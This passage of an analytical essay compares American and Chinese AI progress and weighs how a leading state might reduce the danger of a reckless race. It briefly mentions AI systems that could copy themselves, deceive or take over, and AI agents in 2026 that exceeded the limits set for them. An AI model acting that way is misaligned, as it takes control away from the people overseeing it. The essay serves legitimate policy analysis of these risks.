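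People's preferences between models' answers are weak evidence of whether those models can do AI research, but a widely quoted figure that makes the gap between American and Chinese models look tiny is based on them. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* reports that the best Chinese model was only 2.7 percent behind the best American one in March 2026. The figure compares their ratings, 1,464 and 1,503, on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The percentage difference between two ratings has no clear meaning, but the difference in points does. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred, so a 39-point lead means that people preferred the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

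Estimates from later in 2026 differ. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the software non-profit Mozilla calculated in September that the capability of open models was doubling every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. But in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned of a nine-month gap, as new American restrictions made it harder for Chinese companies to rent foreign computing power and copy American models.

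In December, however, the Japanese edition of HeadTopics summarised an analysis by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who found Moonshot's newest model only 64 days behind. Raschka keeps to a fixed, older set of tests so he can compare models over time. The index that Tom's Hardware cites had recently added tests on which Chinese models did worse.

### Computing power and the automation of research

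A company's computing power limits how far it can improve on the scores of its current models. Epoch AI figures reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, show that the United States received about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026, while China received less than 10 percent. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

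Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States has 16 times as much computing power for training as China. This advantage implies a 13-month lead, but Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. Heffernan writes for a trading website and the estimate is second-hand, but the remaining lead of about six and a half months is close to the lag testers find.

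If the estimate is right, China is close partly because American companies sell access to their best models. In a takeoff, the leader might keep its newest systems to itself, and China's lag could grow back towards 13 months. With a 13-month lag and capability doubling every four months, the leader's systems would be more than nine times as capable as China's, instead of about three times. Distillation also works better for following a rival than for overtaking it, since the leading company has no better model to copy.

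Released models are an even poorer guide to who is ahead in automating AI research. A laboratory can use a system internally for months before releasing it. If an American company delays a release for safety reasons, China's lag appears to shrink even though nothing has changed inside the laboratories. Automated researchers also need chips to run on. A Chinese laboratory with an equally good model but a seventh of the computing power could run only about a seventh as many copies. The columnist John Rapley, writing in September, judged that self-improving AI did not appear imminent in China, but he gave no measurements (Rapley, 2026, *America and China are stuck in different AI races*).

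Zilan Qian of the research institute GovAI argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China has little hidden strength that could suddenly close the gap. Qian notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but cannot turn it into AI without more advanced chips and memory. China's researchers abroad are not returning in large numbers either. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

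This suggests that China would have only a small chance of overtaking by cutting corners. If that chance were 2 percent, a government with an enmity of 0.6 that saw no other hope would accept at most a 3 percent risk of disaster. A government that deployed AI without trying to overtake could do harm with much less capable systems. The institutes that tested Kimi K3 concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access, and its safeguards did not stop it.

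### What Chinese officials and engineers say

Chinese officials have acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in September 2026 describes how China's cyberspace regulator addresses it in its annually updated *AI Safety Governance Framework*. In the 2025 edition, the regulator warned of sudden leaps in intelligence that could let AI acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In the 2026 update, it said AI was increasingly able to act on people's behalf, interact with the physical world and deceive.

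In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain "always under human control". He then objected to countries that put their own security above that of others, which the report interprets as criticism of American limits on chip exports. In September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others called for slower progress, China's foreign ministry dismissed such American appeals as "fearmongering" meant to hold back a rival. The report concludes that China worries about catastrophe but intends to catch up first.

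Some engineers at China's leading laboratories think the danger is remote because their models are behind. They may well be right about their current models. But if Chinese laboratories are four to nine months behind, they will have systems like those in the July attack on Hugging Face sometime between about November 2026 and April 2027. The date could be somewhat later because OpenAI was using an unreleased model. Engineers who came to see the danger as remote while working with weaker systems could be slow to change their minds.

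None of these statements shows how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be. Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, so he clearly considers the stakes high. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed threats to Communist Party rule among the dangers of AI, especially if foreign adversaries exploit it. A ruler who expected to lose power after a defeat could have an enmity close to 1. But Chen was listing ways to misuse AI, not claiming that finishing second would bring down the government. Officials may also hide their fear of losing so as not to look weak, or play down the danger of AI to resist American pressure.

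Some people in Chinese AI outside government seem to find second place tolerable. ChinaTalk's *Open Models are the United Front of AI* translates a humorous Chinese industry blog that accepts a lag of four to six months and makes fun of those who expect a quick victory or a defeat. The blog's writers hope that open models will wear down the American companies over a long contest. Investors have also rewarded companies that are behind. CAISI notes that Z.ai was worth about $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and about $65 billion in July.

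### Whether China is racing at all

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and his colleagues argue that the AI race is largely a story told by American technology companies. One of his co-authors sets out their case in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. In 2018, when American senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal at Facebook, he warned that restrictions could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Companies that sell AI to the armed forces used the same warning to ask for more military spending. Palantir later won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.

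Under President Biden, the focus turned to superintelligence, and some officials came to believe that human-level AI would arrive soon and suddenly and give whoever built it first lasting dominance. According to the Transformer article, evidence suggests that this view misrepresents what China's government wants. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, and Rapley compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner.

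This history is a good reason to be suspicious of the story, because it shows who gained from it. But the story could still be true, since a company can profit from a true warning. The same applies to Amodei, who has warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger while Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public.

Some Chinese organisations also appear to be racing. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. When Anthropic released Mythos in 2026, Chinese officials were alarmed and pushed domestic companies to match it. In July, Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company would spend the next two years trying to build AI that can improve itself. He also promised large investments in safety, including research into how AI systems make decisions. After Elon Musk predicted in June that China would match the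 best American models of the time by early 2027, Tang replied that it would not take that long.

But one company's plan is not state policy, and wanting to be a world leader is much weaker than believing that the winner will dominate everyone else. That belief fits the United States better. Rendall and colleagues, who argue against such a race, quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. The country with the strongest public case for racing is therefore the one in front. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader cuts corners because a rival is close, and this may describe the present better than any model in which the reckless state is the one behind.

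It is harder to tell whether China's restraint is a choice, because its behaviour so far fits both a preference for useful applications over superintelligence and a shortage of chips. Brookings attributes the direction of Chinese AI both to the government's priorities and to constraints on the industry. If Chinese leaders prefer useful applications, more chips may not change their behaviour. If they have held back only because they lack chips, they might start racing as soon as they have enough.

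### Company commitments that depend on rivals

Some leading companies say openly that their caution depends on what others do. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

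This closely resembles the behaviour of the leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The commitment will also seldom apply, because only one company can have a significant lead at a time, and often none does. When version 3.0 took effect, Google's best model scored 156.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's 155.9 and Anthropic's 155.3, differences far smaller than the margin of error. If all three companies had adopted the same rule, it would not have required any of them to stop.

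OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's conduct rather than on OpenAI's position in the race. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the decision publicly, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer, stating only that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether the rest of the field adopts them.

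People usually defend such clauses by arguing that a careful company that stops alone only leaves the frontier to less careful ones. This worry is reasonable, but in Gan's model stopping alone still lowers the chance of catastrophe, mostly by removing the danger from the company's own systems. A careful company would remove less danger, because its systems were safer to begin with.

Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted by Qian, he writes that any slowdown will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She found that they seemed to think a larger lead was always better. If nobody decides in advance how large the lead has to be, the leading country can always find a reason not to slow down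 yet.

Companies don't always use the freedom that their policies allow, as OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack shows.

### Safety records of leaders and trailing companies

If being behind makes companies careless, trailing developers should have worse safety records. On published evidence, most of them do. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave Anthropic a C+ for safety, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. It gave xAI and Meta a D, and Z.ai and DeepSeek an F. These grades are more than a year old, and they depend heavily on what each company chose to publish.

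Independent tests also found weak safeguards at DeepSeek. In September 2025, CAISI reported that when testers used a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

Newer evidence is more mixed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes open models as only months behind in capability but far behind in safety. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but helped with all ten tasks that involved building attack software when the user stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese models. It was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. Z.ai published no results of its own on safeguards.

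The record of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fits the argument less well than it seems to. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing safety test results, and did not describe its testing until the following month. But Grok 4 was not behind at the time. It scored 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while OpenAI's o3, released in April, scored 147.3. A company that had recently caught up, or one that simply had a different attitude to safety, would have behaved the same way.

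Meta became more careful in one respect while it was behind. In April 2025 it published the weights of Llama 4, and described its safety tests but gave few results. A year later it kept the weights of its new model, Muse Spark, private. Meta was still behind, as Muse Spark scored 155.1 and the best OpenAI model of the time scored 157.7. Meta may have had commercial reasons for the change, but keeping the weights private meant it could still correct or withdraw the model.

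In several cases, leading companies have behaved no better than trailing ones. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, when it was among the best models in the world, but took about three weeks to publish its safety information. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. The most serious known cases of AI agents exceeding the limits set for them in 2026 also involved American models from leading companies. A leader that takes more care can still cause a worse accident because its systems are more capable.

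These comparisons can't separate the effect of being behind from the effects of other differences between the companies. Z.ai and DeepSeek are younger and smaller than Google, and Qian told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society. A better test would follow one company as its position changed. The change in Anthropic's policy comes closest to such a test, and there the company gave up a commitment while in a close race near the front.

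### How far each condition holds

China is close enough to the United States to deploy dangerous AI, and its best models are already useful for attacks. But it is probably too far behind to have much chance of overtaking the United States by cutting corners, at least while its share of new computing power is less than a seventh of the American share. Stealing model weights could change this quickly, though China would still have fewer chips to run the stolen model. Several companies are close enough to overtake one another and have repeatedly done so.

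**Enmity.** Chinese officials describe AI as central to their rivalry with the United States, but there is little public evidence that they see an American victory as close to a disaster. They could believe this without admitting it, so the condition may still hold for China. Companies mostly do not meet it, since investors have valued Z.ai highly while it has been behind, and a company's staff can find other jobs if it fails.

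**Belief in a takeoff** is the condition the Chinese state fits least well. Its regulator has written about sudden leaps in intelligence, but its leaders mostly treat AI as a long industrial contest in which a country can come second and continue to compete. The belief is stronger at American companies, among some American officials and, since July 2026, in the plans of at least one Chinese company. China's leaders could soon adopt it if American laboratories began to widen their lead and stopped releasing their best models.

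## What the leading state could do about it

A leading state has five main options for reducing this danger, each based on a different belief about the trailing state. It can widen its lead, assuming the trailing state will give up once it is far enough behind. It can refuse to race, assuming the trailing state races only because the leader does. It can threaten to sabotage dangerous projects, assuming threats can deter the trailing state. It can agree with the trailing state to slow down, assuming that state will keep an agreement others can check. Or it can make second place easier to accept, assuming the trailing state gambles mainly because it fears defeat. Most proposals treat the United States as the leader and China as the trailing state.

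### Widening the lead

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for widening the lead. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to do extra safety work during a takeoff, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei similarly writes that the size of the American lead limits how much the United States can slow down.

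The leading state can use its lead to pause or slow down. If it is six months ahead, it can stop for five months, or work at half speed for ten, and still finish first if its rival keeps to the same path. A takeoff widens the gap in capability, which gives the rival much more to fear, but it does not give the leader more time. With a four-month lead, the leader's systems may become a thousand times as capable as its rival's, but the leader can still stop for only four months.

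Four months may be far too short. Barnett and Scher think researchers could need decades before they can safely resume work on the most advanced AI. Supporters of a wider lead can reply that AI would do most of the safety research. If it worked 25 times as fast as people do today, four months would equal more than eight years of research at today's pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing, but in *Against racing to AGI* they set out a version of this argument, that researchers may need advanced systems both to study and to help with the work. But people would then have to rely on safety research by systems they do not yet know to be safe.

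Export controls on chips are the main tool for widening the lead, and the United States has both loosened and tightened them. It loosened them to let Nvidia's H200 chips go to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently tried to race. It tightened them in November 2026, a few days before President Trump met Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes new restrictions on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centres abroad.

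Trump's position combines both approaches. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that after the summit he said he wanted only "older chips" to go to China, but warned that China would make its own if the United States sold it none. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while China developed its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If he is right, allowing the sales has done little to keep China dependent on American suppliers.

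Export controls may also make the rival desperate rather than hopeless. The rule for the single gamble shows how. Let w be the trailing state's chance of winning by gambling, k its chance of catching up safely if it waits, and e its enmity. Its expected loss from waiting is then L = (1 − k)e, and it will accept a risk of disaster of up to wL/(1 − L).

| Situation | Chance of catching up safely | Chance of winning by gambling | Enmity | Largest risk of disaster it will accept |
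| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the controls | 25% | 10% | 0.6 | 8.2% |
| Controls end its hope of catching up safely | 0% | 10% | 0.6 | 15% |
| They also halve its chance of winning by gambling | 0% | 5% | 0.6 | 7.5% |
| It also becomes more hostile | 0% | 5% | 0.8 | 20% |
| Its gamble becomes nearly hopeless | 0% | 1% | 0.8 | 4% |

Controls make the trailing state more careful only if they greatly reduce its chance of winning by gambling. Chip controls may not do this at first, because they slow ordinary research, which is the safe way to catch up, but leave the state able to steal a model or stop reviewing what its AI systems do. The controls may also provoke retaliation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November restrictions, and China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later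 that month.

Rendall and colleagues question how Aschenbrenner's plan would end. He seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety, although the current administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would be aligned. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power inside the United States.

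Talk of a permanent lead can itself make rivals more hostile. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes a 2024 essay in which Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and looked forward to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union broke up. A Chinese or Russian official who reads this has good reason to think that defeat would be very bad.

### Refusing to race

A state can refuse to race and keep developing AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing state as one whose main aim is to reach human-level AI before anyone else. Such a state therefore avoids rules that would slow it down and tries to hold back its competitors. A state that refuses to race can still want better medicine, a stronger economy and even a general technological advantage.

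In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the beliefs used to justify a race to build superintelligence also show why it would be self-defeating. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and rival governments understand this. But a rival that understood this would see the American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the project or steal its results. Better American security would make it harder for spies to keep the rival close behind, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

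They consider three ways the United States could race without running a serious risk of war. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing and the United States would not need to beat them. Second, the United States might hide the project, but data centres and their energy use are hard to conceal. Third, China might see no need to attack because it thought it could win. That requires a close race, in which the United States would have none of the spare months that Aschenbrenner wants to spend on safety.

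A state that avoided war would still have to control its AI, and the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would make this harder. If it did control the AI, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race could end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

Whether this should persuade a government to hold back depends on how it ranks four outcomes. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of racing assume the ranking of a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman propose a trust dilemma instead. The numbers are illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the state.

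| | Both hold back | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, while in the trust dilemma it should race only if it expects its rival to. Which dilemma applies depends on whether a state would want to race if its rival held back. Suppose the gain from victory would be a tenth as large as the loss from a disaster. Racing alone is then worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is below about 9 percent. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They argue that any non-negligible risk is enough to make states prefer mutual restraint, but a government that puts a high value on victory could accept a considerable risk.

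In one example, a government would reasonably decide to build superintelligence despite the danger. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore prefers to build. But suppose it considered a Chinese victory only 0.4 times as bad as losing control, and gave China's project the same 10 percent chance of losing control. If losing control counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm from holding back would be 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 0.09, slightly less than the 0.1 from building. A government's estimate of what its rival would do with victory can matter as much as its estimate of the technical danger.

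To avoid relying on a single danger, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five: AI takeover, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. These depend on fairly different assumptions, so someone who rejects one danger may still have to worry about the others. If each had an independent 3 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be about 14 percent. In practice, a badly managed race would probably raise several of these risks together.

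Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against a rival that was certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible because each side influences what the other does. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that Washington could provoke the race it fears, but this is not independent support, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote that later paper.

Refusing to race could go wrong if the trailing state used the time to catch up and remained hostile. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a hostile state is more dangerous when it is close behind than when it is far behind. The leader's restraint would therefore have to reduce hostility as well as the gap. The argument about a decisive advantage also gives companies and governments no reason to slow down if they are competing for ordinary profits and military improvements.

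### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence for states that do not trust each other. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, attacks on its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. MAIM is attractive because neither side has to believe the other's promises, and if the threat works, no one has to carry it out.

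Such a threat is fairly credible when it comes from a state that expects to lose. Suppose an attack has a chance a of restoring an even race, which halves the cost of defeat on average, and a chance q of starting a war as bad as any other shared disaster. If waiting means certain defeat, the attack is worthwhile when

q < ae/(2(1 − e)).

At an enmity of 0.6, the trailing state will accept up to a 15 percent risk of such a war if its chance of success is 20 percent, and a risk of more than 37 percent if its chance of success is 50 percent. The leading state should therefore take the threat seriously, but the trailing state's willingness to accept such risks also makes it dangerous to rely on this form of peace.

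Whether states would attack is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But for now, many officials would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to attack over it. Citing a RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would go to war to stop another from doing something that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly in a takeoff. A race could also worsen a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips.

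*The Manhattan Trap* cites one war game about a race to very advanced AI in which players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This suggests that a trailing state might attack the leader instead of deploying unsafe AI, although players risk little by starting a war in a game.

Barnett and Scher point out that MAIM also requires projects to be secure enough to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists but open enough for rival states to observe and sabotage them. This may be possible while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips in large buildings. It would become much harder if training needed fewer chips or could use many small sites. In 2025 Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney responded to the proposal with an essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead set out to identify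 the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

Sabotage also works best against a large project that aims at dominance, but a trailing state might instead give an existing model control of its air defences or cyber operations. The leading state may then have no obvious target and no clear moment to attack. A state that feared sabotage might also hide its work from outside experts and hurry to finish before anyone noticed. Barnett and Scher rate sabotage as having a medium risk of loss of control and a high risk of war.

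### Slowing down together

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would monitor specialised chips and prepare emergency plans, and could later use them to impose a worldwide halt. A government can support these preparations without agreeing that a halt is necessary, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other threats.

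Others also called in 2026 for international limits on superintelligence or a moratorium on the most advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues' examples include the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* and the philosopher William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*. Such limits would protect the leader from a reckless rival, and everyone else from a leader that skimped on safety.

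The usual objection is that the other side would cheat. In the trust dilemma above, however, monitoring does not have to be very good. Let p be the chance that the rival keeps the agreement. Holding back is worth 10p to the state on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when

10p > 1 + p, or equivalently p > 1/9.

So the state should keep the agreement if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival is doing the same. The threshold is this low because Katzke and Futerman assign a large benefit to mutual restraint. If they had valued it at 3 instead of 10, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident. In the prisoner's dilemma, no level of confidence would be enough to justify keeping the agreement.

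Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare mainly because states have to reveal enough to prove they are complying, but not so much that they endanger their own security. AI in general is a poor candidate for arms control, because military and civilian systems are hard to tell apart and will be in use everywhere. A project to build superintelligence may be a better candidate, because it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and the economy would not yet depend on it.

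That advantage may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. A takeoff would also leave less time to catch cheating. A state that cheats undetected for three months would make its systems about 1.7 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. Governments would therefore need monitoring in place before a takeoff begins.

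A trailing state may suspect that an agreement is a way to keep it in second place. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, under which it would have had to accept inspections and give up its own bomb project while the United States kept its bombs until the new system was working. An agreement on AI would have a better chance if the leader also accepted limits from the start, and if the trailing state feared losing control of AI more than the Soviet government feared the bomb.

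### What came of the US-China dialogue

In May 2026, after a summit in Beijing, the two governments agreed to start official talks on AI. At the time, Bessent stressed the need to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other groups outside government control. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that there had been little cooperation since 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to fire nuclear weapons.

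In late September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They are nearly identical, but the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one refers to AI.

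Bessent described the plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. Neither side committed to slowing down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

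Trump and Xi themselves then discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. According to Xinhua's more general account, which appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Trump also announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", although he had been reluctant to add any guardrails in September. KJZZ reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would take effect.

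The understanding on military decisions addresses one of a trailing state's most dangerous options, letting AI control its weapons. But the two governments have not said which actions count as major or how much human involvement is enough, and TechRadar notes that neither has explained how anyone would check compliance. A person who has ten seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation is involved in the decision but may have no real chance to question it. The understanding also does not cover AI research, where a takeoff would begin.

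If a leading American company discovered a dangerous fault in a model that China had copied, the US government could use the incident channel to warn China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to share. Even then, the other side might not believe a warning. In a tense period, Chinese officials might suspect that an American warning was meant to slow them down.

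Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be about as much as current relations allow. He points out that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. The leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Making defeat easier to bear

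The leading state's remaining option is to reduce enmity directly. It could promise the trailing state a share of the economic benefits of advanced AI, guarantee that it would not use AI to attack the trailing state or overthrow its government, or share what it learns about safety. If these steps worked, the trailing state would have less reason to gamble, even while remaining just as far behind.

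Suppose a credible promise would reduce the trailing state's enmity from 0.6 to 0.4. With a 10 percent chance of winning, it would then accept at most a 7 percent risk of disaster instead of 15 percent. If it thought the leader was only 50 percent likely to keep the promise, its enmity would fall to 0.5 and it would accept at most a 10 percent risk. A promise could therefore have some value even if the trailing state only half believes it.

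The leader would have to keep its promise even after becoming strong enough to break it. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment can change a state's calculations when its survival is at stake. Personal assurances are weaker still. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but The Straits Times points out that Trump has only two years left in office. Rendall and colleagues say that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, although that help might come too late to prevent a race.

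The leader could instead share benefits before it wins, for example by giving the trailing state access to useful AI services. Stafford and Trager's model supports sharing technology over promising money for much the same reason. Sharing technology would be a sacrifice for the leader, because the trailing state might use it to build weapons or catch up. Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether benefit sharing could help states move from threats of sabotage to an agreement that both sides can verify.

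Sharing safety methods is easier to justify on selfish grounds, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the United States telling the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If one state solves a safety problem and publishes the answer, others are likely to adopt it. Sharing would also signal that the leading state did not want a race.

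However, states may respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly. A shared method, like one that a state copies for itself, could lead a state that accepts up to a 15 percent risk of disaster to deploy a system by cutting the system's risk from 20 percent to 10. If the state has a 10 percent chance of winning, the leader would also have to reduce the state's enmity from 0.6 to below 0.5 to prevent this. In this example, the half-believed promise would reduce it only to 0.5.

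Sharing AI safety methods with the trailing state is riskier for the leading state than sharing nuclear locks. A lock that stops a rogue officer from using a weapon does little to help a government win a war, but a method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes it better at fighting, hacking and research. The trailing state could therefore gain both a safer system and a better chance of winning.

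Tests that reveal danger may be safer to share than methods that reduce it. Suppose a government would deploy a system with a 10 percent risk of disaster but not one with a 30 percent risk. If it thought the risk was 10 percent when it was really 30, an accurate test would persuade it not to deploy. A test could also lead a government that had overestimated the risk to go ahead. But governments in a race have strong reasons to underestimate danger, so better tests would probably prevent more reckless deployments than they caused. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described is therefore one of the more promising parts of the dialogue.

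### How the responses interact

The leading state can combine these responses, but some work against each other. In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip controls a few days before it discussed AI safety with China. A large lead may give the leading state more to offer in negotiations, but the trailing state may see the offer as an attempt to make its defeat permanent. Secrecy that protects a lead also makes it harder for the leading state to prove it has slowed down. The table shows the likely effects of each response on its own.

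| Response | Gap | Enmity | Time for safety work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widening the lead | Grows if controls work | Probably rises | More, if the leader chooses to spend its lead |
| Refusing to race | Shrinks if the rival keeps racing | Falls if the rival believes the leader | More, unless the rival's progress forces the leader to speed up |
| Threatening sabotage | Stays limited, because rivals attack a state that pulls ahead | Probably rises | More while the threats work, but a failure could mean war |
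| Slowing down together | Stays roughly the same if both comply | Falls with trust, rises sharply after cheating | Potentially years |
| Making defeat easier to bear | Little change, or shrinks if the leader shares technology | Falls if the promises are credible | More, if a calmer rival lets the leader slow down |
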